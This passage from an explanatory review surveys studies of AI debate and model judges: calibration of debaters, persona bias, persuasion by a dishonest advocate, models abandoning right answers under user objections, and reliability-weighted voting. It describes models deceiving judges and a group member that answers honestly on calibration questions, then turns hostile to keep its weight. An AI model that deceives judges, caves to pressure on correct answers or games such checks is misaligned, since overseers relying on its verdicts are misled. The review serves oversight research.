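| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The models all judged debates. Only three changes were statistically significant: the human gain from debate, GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss.

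Debate raised people's accuracy by 16 points, from below the 50% expected from guessing to not far above it. They finished about nine points ahead of people who had heard one advocate. That gap could be due to chance because, judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people. However, the debate group had started ten points behind.

Most of the models had much less to gain. If a judge is right 85% of the time before a debate, the debate has to correct wrong verdicts at nearly six times the rate at which it overturns right ones just to leave accuracy unchanged. This explains part of the difference between the models and people, but not why Gemma's accuracy fell from 72% to no better than chance.

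After the debates, human judges were right more often when they were highly confident. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which made up 27.6% of the total. Judges who then discussed the case in groups did not become more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

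### When both sides expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found that an advocate's confidence is a poor guide for a judge. Ten models held three-round debates on six policy questions, with 60 debates in each of four set-ups. After each of its speeches, a model stated its chance of winning as a percentage.

| Set-up | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
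|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| A model against its own copy | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| The same, when told that the odds were exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| The same as the second row, with each side's estimates visible to the other | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, and the average across all debaters must be 50%, however unequal the opponents are. An average estimate of 83% is 33 points too high, which is clear without knowing who won. If both sides say 0.83, their mean Brier score is (0.17² + 0.83²)/2, or about 0.36, compared with 0.25 if both say 0.5.

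In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident of winning, which Prasad and Nguyen call a logical impossibility. The two forecasts can't both be right given the same evidence. But each model gave its estimate before reading the opponent's speech from that round, so two sensible debaters who had each just written a strong speech could both briefly expect to win. Over many debates, though, this private information can't lift their average forecast above 50%.

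The rise in confidence is harder to justify than the starting level. By the end, each model had read two of its opponent's speeches, which should leave a calibrated debater's confidence unchanged on average and lower an overconfident debater's. Instead, confidence rose by 7 to 11 points. One likely reason is that each model's input by then also included two more speeches for its own side.

People are overconfident in the same situation. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The estimates also concern winning rather than being right, and the ten models are now old.

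### Reasoning toward an assigned identity

An advocate knows which conclusion it has to defend. A persona can push a model towards a conclusion less openly, by giving it an identity that goes with certain beliefs. When people weigh evidence to reach a conclusion fixed in advance, such as their party's position, psychologists call it motivated reasoning.

*Bias Runs Deep* (2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5's reasoning in various personas. The model scored 33% lower on average when it answered as a physically disabled person than when it answered as an able-bodied one. Disability had little to do with the questions, so the model was apparently applying a stereotype. Dash and colleagues reported in 2025 that assigning models traits such as political affiliation and gender biased them in ways similar to human motivated reasoning.

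Models without a persona behave differently. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four studies of political opinion with a total of 8,558 human participants. In one study, people read about an energy law and agreed more with their party's position if the researchers had told them they would later have to justify their party affiliation.

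Across the conditions of each study, no model's average opinions correlated strongly with people's, and a few correlations were negative. Many comparisons were impossible because the models declined to answer too often.

The result mainly suggests that a motive has to come from the prompt, since a model without a party has no party position to defend. It does not show that models weigh political evidence fairly. Even supplying a motive in the prompt may not be enough, because Pate and colleagues also added demographic details to the prompts for one study and still did not reproduce the human results.

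The clearest evidence on judges comes from another part of the experiment by Carro and colleagues, who told model judges what to believe about a topic before they read the debate. When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. When given a true belief, it chose the true statement 91.4% of the time before and 93.4% after. The debates were the same, but each time Claude moved further toward what it had been told to believe. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved away from the false belief, choosing the true statement 3.5% of the time before the debate and 20.2% after it.

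Claude may have been following instructions rather than deceiving itself, but the difference doesn't matter to someone who wants an impartial verdict. A persona with opinions about the case is a bad choice for a judge, and hearing both sides may not correct its bias.

### What sways a model judge

The case for debate assumes that an honest advocate tries as hard to persuade as a dishonest one. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested what happens when only the dishonest one tries. One copy of a small model explained the right answer neutrally, another argued passionately for a false one, and neither could reply to the other. A third copy picked the answer it thought was right. One question was whether sharks can get cancer, which they can.

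Agarwal and Khanna measured how confident the judge was when it was wrong, as well as how often it was wrong. They divided its total confidence in its wrong verdicts by its total confidence in all its verdicts. Suppose a judge gets 3 of 10 questions wrong, with a confidence of 0.9 when it is wrong and 0.6 when it is right. Its ordinary error rate is 30%, but its confidence-weighted rate is 2.7/(2.7 + 4.2), or 39%. A weighted rate above the ordinary one means that the judge is, on average, more confident in its wrong verdicts than in its correct ones.

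In most of the five models, the weighted rate was lowest when the limit on each answer was about 90 to 120 words. Shorter answers may not have given the judge enough information, and longer ones gave the liar more room for rhetoric. One model, Phi-4, stayed confident even when it was wrong. Since only one side could use rhetoric, these results provide little evidence about a contest between equally determined advocates.

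Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, varied the advocates' skill on both sides. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the human judges. Four models wrote arguments for each party, and 20 judge set-ups decided the cases. No verdict is clearly right in such cases, so the experiment measures the advocates' influence rather than the judges' accuracy.

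The next table shows how often the more successful advocate won in the most lopsided pairing, and how often the verdict changed when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. It also shows how often a judge that had first decided without arguments changed its verdict after reading an argument only for the side it had ruled against.

| Judge | More successful advocate won | Reversed order changed verdict | One-sided argument changed verdict |
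|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano looks like the most independent judge in the first column and the worst in the other two. If a judge can't tell which of two arguments is better, a skilled advocate and a poor one will do about equally well before it, so its randomness will look like independence.

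Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments matters to almost all the judges, but the evidence is weak for the best ones. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict on a case 92% of the time, so two runs of the same case would differ 8 to 15% of the time by chance. Its verdict changed 11% of the time when the order was switched, which is within that range. GPT-5-nano's verdict changed 58% of the time, above its chance range of 28 to 40%, which indicates that it was sensitive to order.

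A judge's openness to persuasion is not a fault if the better advocate has found better arguments. To test whether better arguments help an advocate win, the researchers had each of two advocates argue against a copy of itself that had also read a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. Legal content therefore affects who wins, but it may not explain most of the advantage some advocates have.

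Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed its verdict more often when a one-sided argument came as a user's reply to its earlier verdict (55% of cases) than when the same kind of argument appeared on its own (11%).

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, studied this difference on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They found questions on which two models disagreed, then showed the first model the second model's answer in several ways. In one, the first model judged between the two answers side by side. In others, the second model's answer came as a user's objection in the same conversation. The results below are averages for eight models.

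| How the other answer appeared | Right first answers abandoned | Wrong first answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 64% |
| As an objection with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 59% |
| As a flat assertion without reasons | 75.7% | 92.9% | 55% |

All the models except GPT-4o mini were more likely to accept the other answer when it was presented as a reasoned objection than when the two answers were shown side by side. They accepted it most often when it was simply asserted, which was also when they were worst at telling right answers from wrong ones.

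By the earlier rule for debates, a challenge raises accuracy only when the model's first answers are right less often than the figure in the last column. About half were right in this experiment, by design, so every kind of challenge helped. If a model were right 90% of the time and a challenger always argued for another answer, the same rates would lower its accuracy to 68% in the side-by-side condition, 56% after reasoned objections and 31% after flat assertions. The rates would probably be lower on easy questions, but the calculation shows how constant challenges can make an accurate model less accurate.

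A user who wants a model to consider an objection should therefore put both answers into a new conversation and ask which is better, as Kim and Khashabi recommend.

### Weighting each participant by its record

If a judge can't reliably recognize good arguments, a record of past answers can show who tends to be right. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) uses such records in a four-step method for combining the views of three models that discuss a question over three rounds.

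1. Each model labels its contributions as proposals, challenges or concessions, and says which answer they concern.
2. A program counts how often each model supported each answer. It ignores the wording of the arguments and any confidence that the models state.
3. From about 25 questions with known answers, the program estimates each model's reliability, μ, which is the chance that its support goes to the right answer.
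4. The program gives each model a weight based on its reliability and computes a probability for every answer.

For a question with two possible answers and one statement from each model, the weight is

w = ln(μ/(1 − μ))

A model that is right 74% of the time has a weight of 1.05, and one that is right 68% of the time has a weight of 0.75. A model that is right half the time has a weight of zero. One that is right 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so the program counts its support for an answer as evidence against that answer.

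The table compares this method with a majority vote and with a method in which a single model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores them. The task was to judge whether medical and other claims were true. In the last column, two of the group's three models persistently tried to mislead it.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy with two hostile members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
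| Majority vote | 73.4% | 0.160 | 0.212 | 36.9% |
| Reliability weighting | 75.1% | 0.016 | 0.181 | 73.4% |
| One model scores both sides | 78.8% | 0.165 | 0.199 | Does not use the group |

Reliability weighting cut the calibration error to a tenth of that from voting. Voting is badly calibrated because a unanimous vote implies 100% confidence, but unanimous groups were wrong 18% of the time.

Most of this improvement does not require weights or discussion. When Stan and Napoletano used the same labelled questions to correct the vote's confidence, its calibration error fell to 0.006, lower than with reliability weighting. The weights themselves raised accuracy by 1.7 points (95% interval 1.0 to 2.4). The later rounds of discussion changed the number of correct decisions by a net 17 out of 4,500, so weighting the first answers would have done almost as well.

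Writing arguments for both sides and scoring them gave the highest accuracy in the table, but the model that did this was stronger than any member of the group. Its scores were as badly calibrated as the vote's because they measured how far one side was ahead, not how likely it was to be right.

Reliability weighting helps most when some members are consistently wrong. In that case, the accuracy of majority voting fell to 37%, while reliability weighting stayed at 73% because the program had learned to discount the hostile members' votes or count them as evidence for the opposite answer. This works only if those members also give wrong answers on the labelled questions. A member that answers those questions honestly and turns hostile later will keep its high weight until its reliability is measured again.

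When a coin toss decides which side an advocate argues, the advocate has a reliability of 50%, so the formula gives its position zero weight. The program counts any concession the advocate makes but discards the advocate's evidence, so it could not have replaced the judges who had never read the story and needed the quotations.
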